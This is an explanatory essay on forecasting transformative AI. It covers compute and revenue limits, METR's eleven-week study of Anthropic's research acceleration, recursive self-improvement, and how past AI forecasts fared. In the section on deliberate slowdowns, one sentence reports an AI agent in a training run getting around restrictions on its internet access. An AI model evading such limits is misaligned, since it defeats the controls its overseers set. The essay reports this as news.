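Spending can't grow this fast for long. The four companies planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and three more increases of 77% would take them to $4 trillion in 2029, more than an eighth of America's current annual output. They could afford that only if AI were already earning enormous sums. A forecaster who uses such growth until 2029 to explain how AI becomes transformative is therefore close to assuming the conclusion.

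Revenue has kept up so far. In the spring, Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised eightfold rate in early 2026. But Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so total growth sped up partly because Anthropic made up a larger share of the revenue. Now that Anthropic has caught up, it can no longer grow by taking OpenAI's share of the market, and total growth could slow.

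Chip prices determine how much computation the money buys. The price of renting AI chips had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but Todd found that it rose by 30% in four months. If spending grows by 77%, companies can buy about 2.5 times as much computation when chips get 30% cheaper, but only about 1.4 times as much when chips get 30% more expensive. Manufacturers will respond to high prices by building more factories, but that takes years, so a shortage could slow progress in 2027 and 2028 even if investors keep providing money.

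Electricity is a problem mainly for the largest sites. In September, Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre, at about 946 megawatts. If the largest site's power doubled every year, it would reach about 7.6 gigawatts in September 2029, roughly the output of seven or eight large nuclear reactors. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single site might get one to five gigawatts by 2030. Within that limit, companies would have to spread a training run over several sites, which is possible but harder, or accept slower growth.

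In that 2024 study, Epoch AI considered the physical limits together and concluded that by 2030 a company could probably train a model with about 10,000 times the computation used for GPT-4, if it was willing to pay. It found that power and chips were the tightest limits. So growth in training computation looks feasible for most of the period to 2029, but whether anybody will pay for it is much less certain.

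Progress in algorithms has no comparable limit in sight. Epoch AI estimates that the computation needed for a given result halved about every eight months, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. Nobody knows whether this will continue to 2029, because it depends on discoveries. It also depends on chips, because many ideas that work on small models fail on large ones, so researchers have to test them on large models too.

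### Ord's slowdown

Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027. One argument in his essays on AI and computing power is that scaling up reinforcement learning, which has driven many of the recent gains, will cost far more than it did at first. Developers started from almost nothing, as Amodei also noted, so the first few increases added little to their total costs. A company that spends $99 million training a model on text and $1 million on reinforcement learning can increase the latter tenfold and raise its total bill by only 9%. Once it spends $50 million on each, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the bill from $100 million to $550 million.

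Ord's argument gives good reason to expect progress to slow, but it doesn't imply that progress will stop. If computation grows fourfold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, together they equal a twelvefold increase in computation. If computation then grows only twofold a year, the combined increase is sixfold. Benchmark scores have tended to rise with the logarithm of computation, and log 6 is 72% of log 12, so progress would slow by a little over a quarter. A doubling time of 131 days for METR's time horizon would lengthen to about 182 days.

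At the slower rate, AI would take twelve months instead of nine to get from a 40-hour horizon to METR's one-month landmark of 167 hours. The difference is larger over three years, when the horizon would grow about 65-fold instead of 330-fold. If the chip shortage also slowed the search for better algorithms, progress would slow further. Such a slowdown matters more for a forecast about 2029 than for one about 2027.

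METR saw no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next twelve months, which is evidence against a severe slowdown there before late 2027, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding is only weak evidence about 2028 or 2029, and Ord could still be right about those years.

### When companies slow down on purpose

Companies can also choose to slow down, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026. In August, OpenAI announced it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th. In September, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, OpenAI paused further training and tool use for its most capable models. Anthropic stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

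A two-week pause barely affects a three-year forecast, because it delays later models by about two weeks, or less if researchers use the time for other work. METR's study covered the months when Anthropic paused some training and Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and METR still judged that the company was progressing about twice as fast as before.

A coordinated slowdown would matter far more. If companies worked at half speed from January 2027, a milestone due that December would arrive in December 2028. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic was prepared in June to slow down or pause only if its closest rivals verifiably did the same. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, but Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Companies would also find it much harder to accept a slowdown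 than to endorse one.

Many of the forecasts that people quote leave out the possibility of a serious slowdown. If a forecaster thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, and gives a milestone a 50% chance in 2027 without one and a 10% chance with one, the overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 10%, or 38%. Someone who quotes the 50% without saying that it assumes no slowdown overstates how likely the forecaster thinks the milestone is.

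### How AI research could feed on itself

AI that helps researchers can offset a slowdown in the other inputs. Better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI. Whether this loop fades or compounds depends on two numbers: how much faster each advance makes the research, *s*, and how much more work each advance takes than the one before, *d*. If the first advance takes *T* months, the *n*th takes

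*T* × (*d*/*s*)ⁿ⁻¹

Each advance takes longer than the last when *d* is larger than *s*, even though the researchers keep getting faster, and less time when *s* is larger. In the table, the first advance takes six months. The fading case has *d* = 1.5 and *s* = 1.2, and the compounding case has *d* = 1.2 and *s* = 1.5.

| Advance | Months needed if the loop fades | Months needed if it compounds |
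|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 7.5 | 4.8 |
| Third | 9.4 | 3.8 |
| Fourth | 11.7 | 3.1 |
| Fifth | 14.6 | 2.5 |
| Total | 49 | 20 |

In the compounding case, the first advance takes 6 months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before, so infinitely many advances would take 6/(1 − 0.8), or 30 months. Doubling times on superexponential curves shrink in a similar way. A shortage of chips for experiments, or some other limit, would stop the acceleration before 30 months had passed, but several years' worth of advances could arrive within a few months before that.

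The two cases are hard to tell apart early on, because the first two advances take 13.5 months in one and 10.8 months in the other, and real advances don't come in equal, countable steps. A company could also double its speed once, because AI has taken over the easy parts of research, and then stay at the new speed. Evidence that AI has sped up research shows that *s* is greater than 1. A forecaster who expects an intelligence explosion also needs evidence that *s* exceeds *d* and will continue to.

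### Faster researchers and faster progress

If AI speeds up only part of an experiment, the experiment as a whole speeds up by less. In a ten-day experiment, a researcher might spend four days writing code and six waiting for a model to train. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the experiment still takes 6.4 days, so the researcher gets results only about 1.6 times as fast.

In the spring, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that AI had made Anthropic's researchers about 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimated that this would make AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast, since progress also depends on computing power. If the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to some power *k*, these figures give a *k* of log 1.2/log 1.6, or about 0.39. The table applies the same rule to what Anthropic's staff have reported about their own productivity.

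| AI that the staff were using | Productivity they reported | Implied pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times | 1.7 times |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 times | 2.0 times |
| Newest internal model, October | about 12 times | 2.6 times |

The rule is crude, and *k* would fall if experiments became the main obstacle. But it shows how individuals could see a twelvefold gain while their company moves only two or three times as fast.

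The self-reported productivity gains deserve a large discount. In METR's 2025 trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, programmers expected AI to cut their task times by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut them by 20%, but it had increased them by 19%. The tools have improved enormously since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much time they save. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised its staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the exact question was and how long people spent answering it.

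Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. A test reported by Tom's Hardware is harder to inflate. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Speeding up code is a real research skill, but it is unusually easy to measure because a computer can time the result.

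### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's November report got a lot of attention because outsiders cannot measure research speed at a company. Four METR researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts and internal analyses.

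Most people on the project came to believe that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, which the team hadn't expected. Research tends to yield less as it goes on, and progress depends heavily on computation, so METR had thought a clear acceleration would require remarkable growth in some input other than computation.

Anthropic had already published a speed-up of 1.7 on its index of benchmark scores, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Outsiders looking only at released models could therefore have missed part of the acceleration.

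METR tentatively credits AI with 80% of the acceleration, so AI alone would have sped up progress to about 1.7 times its earlier rate. By the rough rule above, researchers would have to be about four times as productive to achieve that. This is far more than Greenblatt estimated in the spring and about a third of what the staff reported in October.

According to METR, people at Anthropic still do the research, with AI mainly assisting them, though there are signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part. A forecast that AI will replace the researchers depends on that autonomous work, because a very good assistant could double a team's pace without ever being able to run the project.

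In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR told the public that the August report had understated the acceleration.

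In September, Anthropic still found no sustained twofold acceleration. Its document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, as Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). All these estimates lie within METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so they conflict less than a threshold of exactly two suggests, since that threshold would separate even 1.97 from 2.03.

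Anthropic's safety policy uses the pace of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### Was it really AI?

A doubling of Anthropic's pace could have other causes. Apart from the narrowness of the tests, METR gives two reasons why its estimate may be too high. Some improvements in Anthropic's research may not have come from AI, and its pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration.

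The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, develops this into a rival explanation, that Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's didn't speed up like this until late 2025, when their pace also doubled. Each company sped up once. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reasoning, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as in the early years, but they aren't.

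This explanation has considerable support. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models seemed to have caused the earlier acceleration, which happened when AI could do very little research. The same account would also explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes models from every developer. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR offers two other explanations for the drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

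OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. In a study released after METR's, OpenAI found only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a similar measure, although many of its employees were using tens of thousands of dollars' worth of AI a day, according to Mother Jones. If AI assistance were enough to double the pace of research, a company that used so much of it should have seen a larger increase. This evidence isn't decisive, because the two companies may use AI differently, or OpenAI's pauses may have slowed its progress. Still, of the two explanations, only nostalgebraist's predicts such a small increase.

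A single large model could also distort the trend. Todd noted in April that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests a much larger model and a one-off jump that Anthropic couldn't keep repeating. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, which counts against this as a full explanation. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits quite well. If so, Anthropic has still sped up, but a forecaster should extend a trend 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one, not 1.9 times.

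Naam's claim that real work lags far behind the benchmarks is compatible with the doubling METR found, which applies only to well-specified tasks. The feedback loop depends on useful research, so it would be weaker than the benchmark scores imply if progress on messy problems were slower.

METR's staff also saw evidence that these critics had not seen, and had access to data on how algorithms and training methods had improved. This is a reason to take their figure of 80% seriously, though METR presents it as a guess rather than a measurement.

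### Forecasts after the report

METR's report led several prominent forecasters to expect transformative AI sooner. The AI Futures Project forecasts when AI researchers will become superhuman, meaning that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In its update for "Q3.5" of 2026, its forecasters' medians for this milestone ranged from May to November 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's forecast had moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to Mowshowitz. Kokotajlo had put the chance of an acceleration like the one that happened at only about 4%.

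These revisions are large partly because their model has compounding feedback, so a small change in today's speed can move the date of full automation by years. The group calculated that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. That lead is small, but Lifland's earlier median was based on a pace well behind the schedule.

Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, warned about AI's consequences but did not give a median forecast for automated research. Mother Jones quotes him as seeing "a reasonable chance" of a world in which, within six months, a disaster kills very large numbers of people or somebody overthrows the government. He called for a pause until researchers are much better at making AI safe and secure.

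Cotra is more cautious than the quotations from her suggest. She said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but a naive extrapolation assumes that nothing will get in the way. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". She also agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and much better concrete evidence.

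Mowshowitz thinks the revisions go in the right direction, but that people should have made many of them months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people are now "overreacting" by treating full superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than just possible.

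An acceleration from 1.5 to 1.9 within a few months could be the start of compounding growth or the result of a few good models, and the public data aren't enough to tell which. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by Todd, based on how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads, that makes nearly full automation plausible by the end of 2027. The extrapolation relies on less than a year of data and on the company's own ratings, and it assumes that the last part of the work will be as easy to automate as the first.

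These revisions largely rest on the same piece of evidence, so treating them as independent would count it several times. The AI Futures Project named METR's report as the biggest single influence on its update. Cotra works at METR and is married to Christiano.

### How far should redacted evidence move a forecast?

METR's full report ran to about a hundred pages before Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat quotes. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but considers the details commercially sensitive and too useful to competitors.

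That explanation is reasonable. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it all together, so the redacted evidence was probably not decisive. The explanation might still suggest that this evidence is stronger than what Anthropic left in, since a company has little reason to hide a method that doesn't work. Mowshowitz reads METR as hinting that it is.

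The public has expert testimony instead, and the value of that testimony depends on how likely METR would be to reach this conclusion if it were false. METR is more credible because it takes no payment from AI companies, its staff expected a smaller effect, it published its internal disagreements, and it contradicted Anthropic's public account.

There are other reasons for caution. METR needs Anthropic's permission to do this work again. Some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and one team member received a job offer from Anthropic during the study and turned it down. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through the study, Anthropic withdrew from a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it an interest in seeming to move quickly, though its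 August report had understated its pace.

A reader can put rough numbers on this. Imagine someone who thought before November that there was a 30% chance that AI had already roughly doubled Anthropic's pace. She thinks METR would report such a doubling 80% of the time if it were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. The report therefore multiplies her odds by four:

(30/70) × (80/20) = 1.71, or a probability of 63%

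If the redactions and METR's dependence on Anthropic make her trust it less, she might use 70% and 35% instead. That only doubles the odds, so she ends up at 46%.

She then has to estimate how likely a doubled pace makes a particular milestone. Say she gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 a 50% chance if the doubling is real and 15% if it isn't. Before the report, she thought the doubling had a 30% chance of being real, so her overall probability was 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 15%, or about 26%. Afterwards it is 37% if she trusts METR a lot and 31% if she trusts it less. These inputs are invented, but they show that even a fairly trusting reader can take the report very seriously and still think the milestone probably won't arrive by the end of 2027. For her probability to rise much further, she would have to believe that a doubled pace makes an explosion very likely, and METR's report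 contains no public evidence that the loop compounds.

Someone who started with a very low probability should raise it by a larger factor. If she had given the doubling a 5% chance, the same fourfold increase in the odds would bring her to 17%. Anthropic's redactions would justify dismissing the report only if METR was just as likely to announce a doubling whether or not one had happened. That is hard to believe, because the people at METR hadn't expected to find one.

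Outsiders should be able to reduce much of this uncertainty without anyone's permission. On the chart that dprkay redrew, Anthropic's scores have recently been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with roughly 15 before. After six months, the two rates would produce scores about seven points apart, several times the gap between an early version of one of Anthropic's models and the finished one. By the middle of 2027, Anthropic will presumably have released the models that METR saw in secret. Outsiders can then test them to see whether the faster pace has lasted, and check whether OpenAI and Google have sped up too.

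## How past short-range forecasts turned out

In October, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of forecasts about 2025 and 2026 in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it slightly.

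Todd has a stake in this result, because he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and fast progress makes that article look better. He also grades his own forecasts and sits on one of the panels he scores. His main self-criticism is that he expected too little progress, which is an easy fault for someone with his views to admit. But most of the outcomes are published scores and revenues, which anyone can look up.

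The timing of Todd's scoring is a bigger problem than his interests. He scored the forecasts in October, but many of them are for the end of 2026. The record score on a test can only rise, so a forecast can be proved too low months before the deadline but can't be proved too high until the deadline passes. Counting failures early therefore overstates the share that are underestimates. For example, Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would have $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. He suspects this was too high, but nobody can count it as a miss until January.

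### Superforecasters, experts and the public

Todd belongs to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute has used the panel to survey experts, superforecasters and members of the public since the summer of 2025. The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with Todd's and with what happened.

| Question | Panel's forecast | Todd's forecast | Outcome so far | Panel's error |
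|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | mostly below Todd's | 32% | 94% by September 2026 | more than 60 points too low |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score on hard problems, end of 2026 | 14% (experts) | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 | 39 points too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 | not settled, probably too low |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% | not stated | 5.7% | 1.7 points too low |
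| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | not stated | $100 billion by July 2026 | at least $10 billion too low |

In late 2025, experts forecast how AI would score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems. They expected AI to reach 33% at the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The hard set had only 15 problems, according to a note on the institute's post, so a difference of a few problems can look like an error of five years. The experts' shorter-range forecast was in effect that AI would solve two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though no single model had solved more than one. The experts were too cautious, but a few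 problems on one small test are weak evidence of how cautious they were.

The forecasts of the time horizon are more revealing because METR's trend was already well known. The panel answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts AI's best 80% horizon at 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. To reach 3.4 hours by the end of December, the horizon would have to double every 216 days, which is slower than the 196 days METR found since 2019. The 131-day doubling time would give 5.8 hours, almost exactly Todd's forecast.

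On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview with an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. This estimate exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, more than seven months before the forecast date. Naam puts the same model at about four hours, which would have exceeded all three. The panelists seem to have expected progress to slow immediately.

Progress in mathematics surprised people most. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems. Todd put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance of it happening that year at 5%, according to Astral Codex Ten. OpenAI announced a solution to one that September, though mathematicians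 could take several years to confirm it. Todd reports that AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems by October. Marcus had called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, "pure fantasy," but Todd credits Schmidt as one of the few who expected this progress.

People have underestimated some technologies, such as AI and solar power, but overestimated others. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor cite against estimates of extinction risk, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Participants underestimated AI's scores on all four benchmarks, but the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that they were too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.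 Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

Forecasters have also overestimated some aspects of AI progress. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an earlier analysis of a forecasting contest with cash prizes, found that participants underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

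The 2022 tournament also offers some support for presuming that trends will continue. Neither individual superforecasters and experts nor the median of their forecasts beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute cautions that such rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

### People who expected fast progress

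The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made specific predictions about that year. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the project's own assessment, estimates that progress on quantitative measures was roughly 65% as fast as predicted.

For each prediction, the graders compared the actual change in a quantity with its change in the scenario. They had expected AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, to rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The best model reached 74.5%, gaining 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth. Their revenue prediction was much closer, at $18 billion a year compared with the roughly $20 billion OpenAI reached. OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October, while the leading company in the scenario reached that value in June.

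The overall grade depends heavily on how one averages these results. Grouping the predictions into categories gives 58–66%, while treating them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred categories because seven of the fifteen individual predictions concerned computing power. The grade for the time horizon also depends on which forecast path is used for comparison. The time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path the group originally published, which contained an error.

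The AI Futures Project thinks one of its lowest grades may also be too harsh, because AI's help with research did grow during the year. The scenario had estimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, and the group lowered that estimate because of METR's trial, in which programmers worked more slowly with AI.

Todd, citing an update from the group, says that by August 2026 the world had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. At 80%, it would happen from the middle of 2027 to the autumn of 2028.

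This conversion assumes that the rest of the scenario is as accurate as its beginning. The predictions for 2025 were about test scores, money and computing power. Even if all of them were right, the scenario could still be wrong about whether automated research leads to superintelligence within a year.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 failed sooner. On 14 January, when the record for METR's 50% time horizon was about five hours, her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. In February METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

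Her first forecast may not turn out as badly as she feared, and she may have overcorrected after the surprise. Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours for September's models, which is right at her original 80th percentile, although METR had changed the mix of tasks by then. To get from 40 hours in early September to 100 by the end of December, the horizon would have to double about every 90 days, which matches the fastest rate METR has found.

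Other forecasts by people who expected fast progress have a mixed record. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that AGI would arrive by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his main predictions as on track, two as still open, two as too early to grade and one as clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would become less important. Predictions of specific events also fail often. *Predictions* (2026), State of AI Report's own grading of ten forecasts made a year earlier, records two hits, five partial hits and three misses.

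### Company leaders

When company leaders predicted that something would happen within six months, Todd thinks that anyone who assumed it would take six to eighteen would have done "pretty well". The record looks worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that lists eleven of the best-known forecasts by company leaders. Five had been settled by September, and only one of those had come true.

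| Speaker and date | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI will be smarter than any single human | end of 2025 | missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | end of 2025 | missed, in the ledger's judgement |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | missed |
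| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | AI will be smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | open |

The ledger and Todd disagree less than it seems. The ledger counts a forecast that comes true three months late as a miss, whereas Todd allows up to a year's delay on a six-month forecast. The ledger also picks out the loudest claims, which are probably less careful than most. The one forecast it counts as correct came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, who bet that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Two AI models check the ledger's verdicts. It has only five settled forecasts, which are far too few to give a reliable success rate.

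The two missed claims from early 2025 are also vague. Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote that agents "may" join the workforce and did not say how many would count. The AI Futures Project notes that agents for everyday chores struggled to find users in 2025, but Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of more than $500 million a year by September. So agents had started to change programming and very little else. Amodei did not say whose code he meant. AI might write 90% of the code at an AI company long before it does at a bank, and a forecaster who doesn't specify the group can later cite whichever one reached 90% first.

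Some AI company leaders push back their predicted dates. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Musk said in 2025 that superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". Marcus complains that when Amodei gave a new estimate of two to three years, interviewers did not ask him about an earlier prediction that had already slipped by a year.

Leaders who are "only a little too optimistic" about the next few months could still be wrong by years about AGI, because the same proportional delay adds more time to a longer forecast. If events take between one and three times as long as leaders say, a six-month forecast can be up to a year late, and a three-year forecast up to six years late. Amodei's forecast for 2026 or 2027 ran for up to three years from January 2025. Tripling that would put the latest date at the end of 2033. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to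 forecasts of that length, since they have not come due.

### Wrong in one direction, or too sure

The panels and the company leaders were biased, meaning that most of their errors went in one direction. Overconfidence is a different fault: giving ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster who always guesses too late should move her dates earlier, while an overconfident one should widen her ranges at both ends. One group showed both faults in a single survey.

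At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people predicted AI progress in 2025 for the website AI Digest. Most were fairly junior, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives their median forecasts and the share of their 80% intervals that contained the outcome. For well-calibrated forecasters, that share would average about 80%.

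| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30 billion | 58% |
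| Share of Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The table leaves out a fifth benchmark, whose result Epoch AI later revised. Across the other four, an average of 80% of the intervals contained the outcome, which is a good result. The medians were too high in some cases and too low in others. These forecasters expected much faster progress than the experts on the institute's panel, and their benchmark forecasts were about right.

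The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate partly by luck, however. OpenAI's o3 made its big jump on the test while people were still submitting forecasts. The median before its release was about 30% too low, and the median afterwards was about 10% too high. Epoch AI's reviewer also overestimated the score, expecting it to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and now thinks he read too much into o3.

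The group's revenue forecasts tended to be too low, and they were overconfident. The median was barely half the true figure, and more than two fifths of the intervals missed it. The organisers had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion a year, when the companies were earning about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would only double or triple, which would have given them at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold.

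The computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini found a way to measure overconfidence in forecasts before the outcomes are known. In late 2024 he asked readers of his website 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and told them to answer with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the true value. If three people give ranges of 10–20, 30–40 and 50–60, at most one can be right, whatever happens. In *AI forecasting retrospective* (2025), Carlini found that his readers' answers were nearly as scattered. On a question about how AI would rank in programming contests, no possible result would fall inside more than half of the ranges. He found the same overconfidence on every question, both among readers who expected AI to take everyone's job and among those who thought it was a fad.

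His method can show that people's ranges are too narrow, but not whether they expect too much or too little. It also detects overconfidence only when people disagree. If all his readers gave the same narrow range, they would pass the test and could still all be wrong.

Experts show a milder form of the same problem. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. If this holds for variance, the typical expert's own spread is √0.5, or about 71%, of the spread of the panel's combined forecasts. An expert who has no reason to think she knows better than the others should therefore give a range about 40% wider than she would from her own evidence alone.

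### What one surprise is worth

A Brier score measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of the gold-medal performance it achieved at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Measured by squared error, where lower is better, the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, on this question and the experts score 0.84. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

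But events with a 2.3% chance should happen about one time in 43. Imagine each group gave the same probability to 43 unrelated events and only one happened.

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when 1 event in 43 happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% (superforecasters) | 0.955 | 0.0005 | 0.023 |
| 8.6% (experts) | 0.835 | 0.007 | 0.027 |
| 50% (coin toss) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

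The superforecasters would now rank first, so we can't conclude from one surprise that they judged badly. We need to know how they did on other questions.

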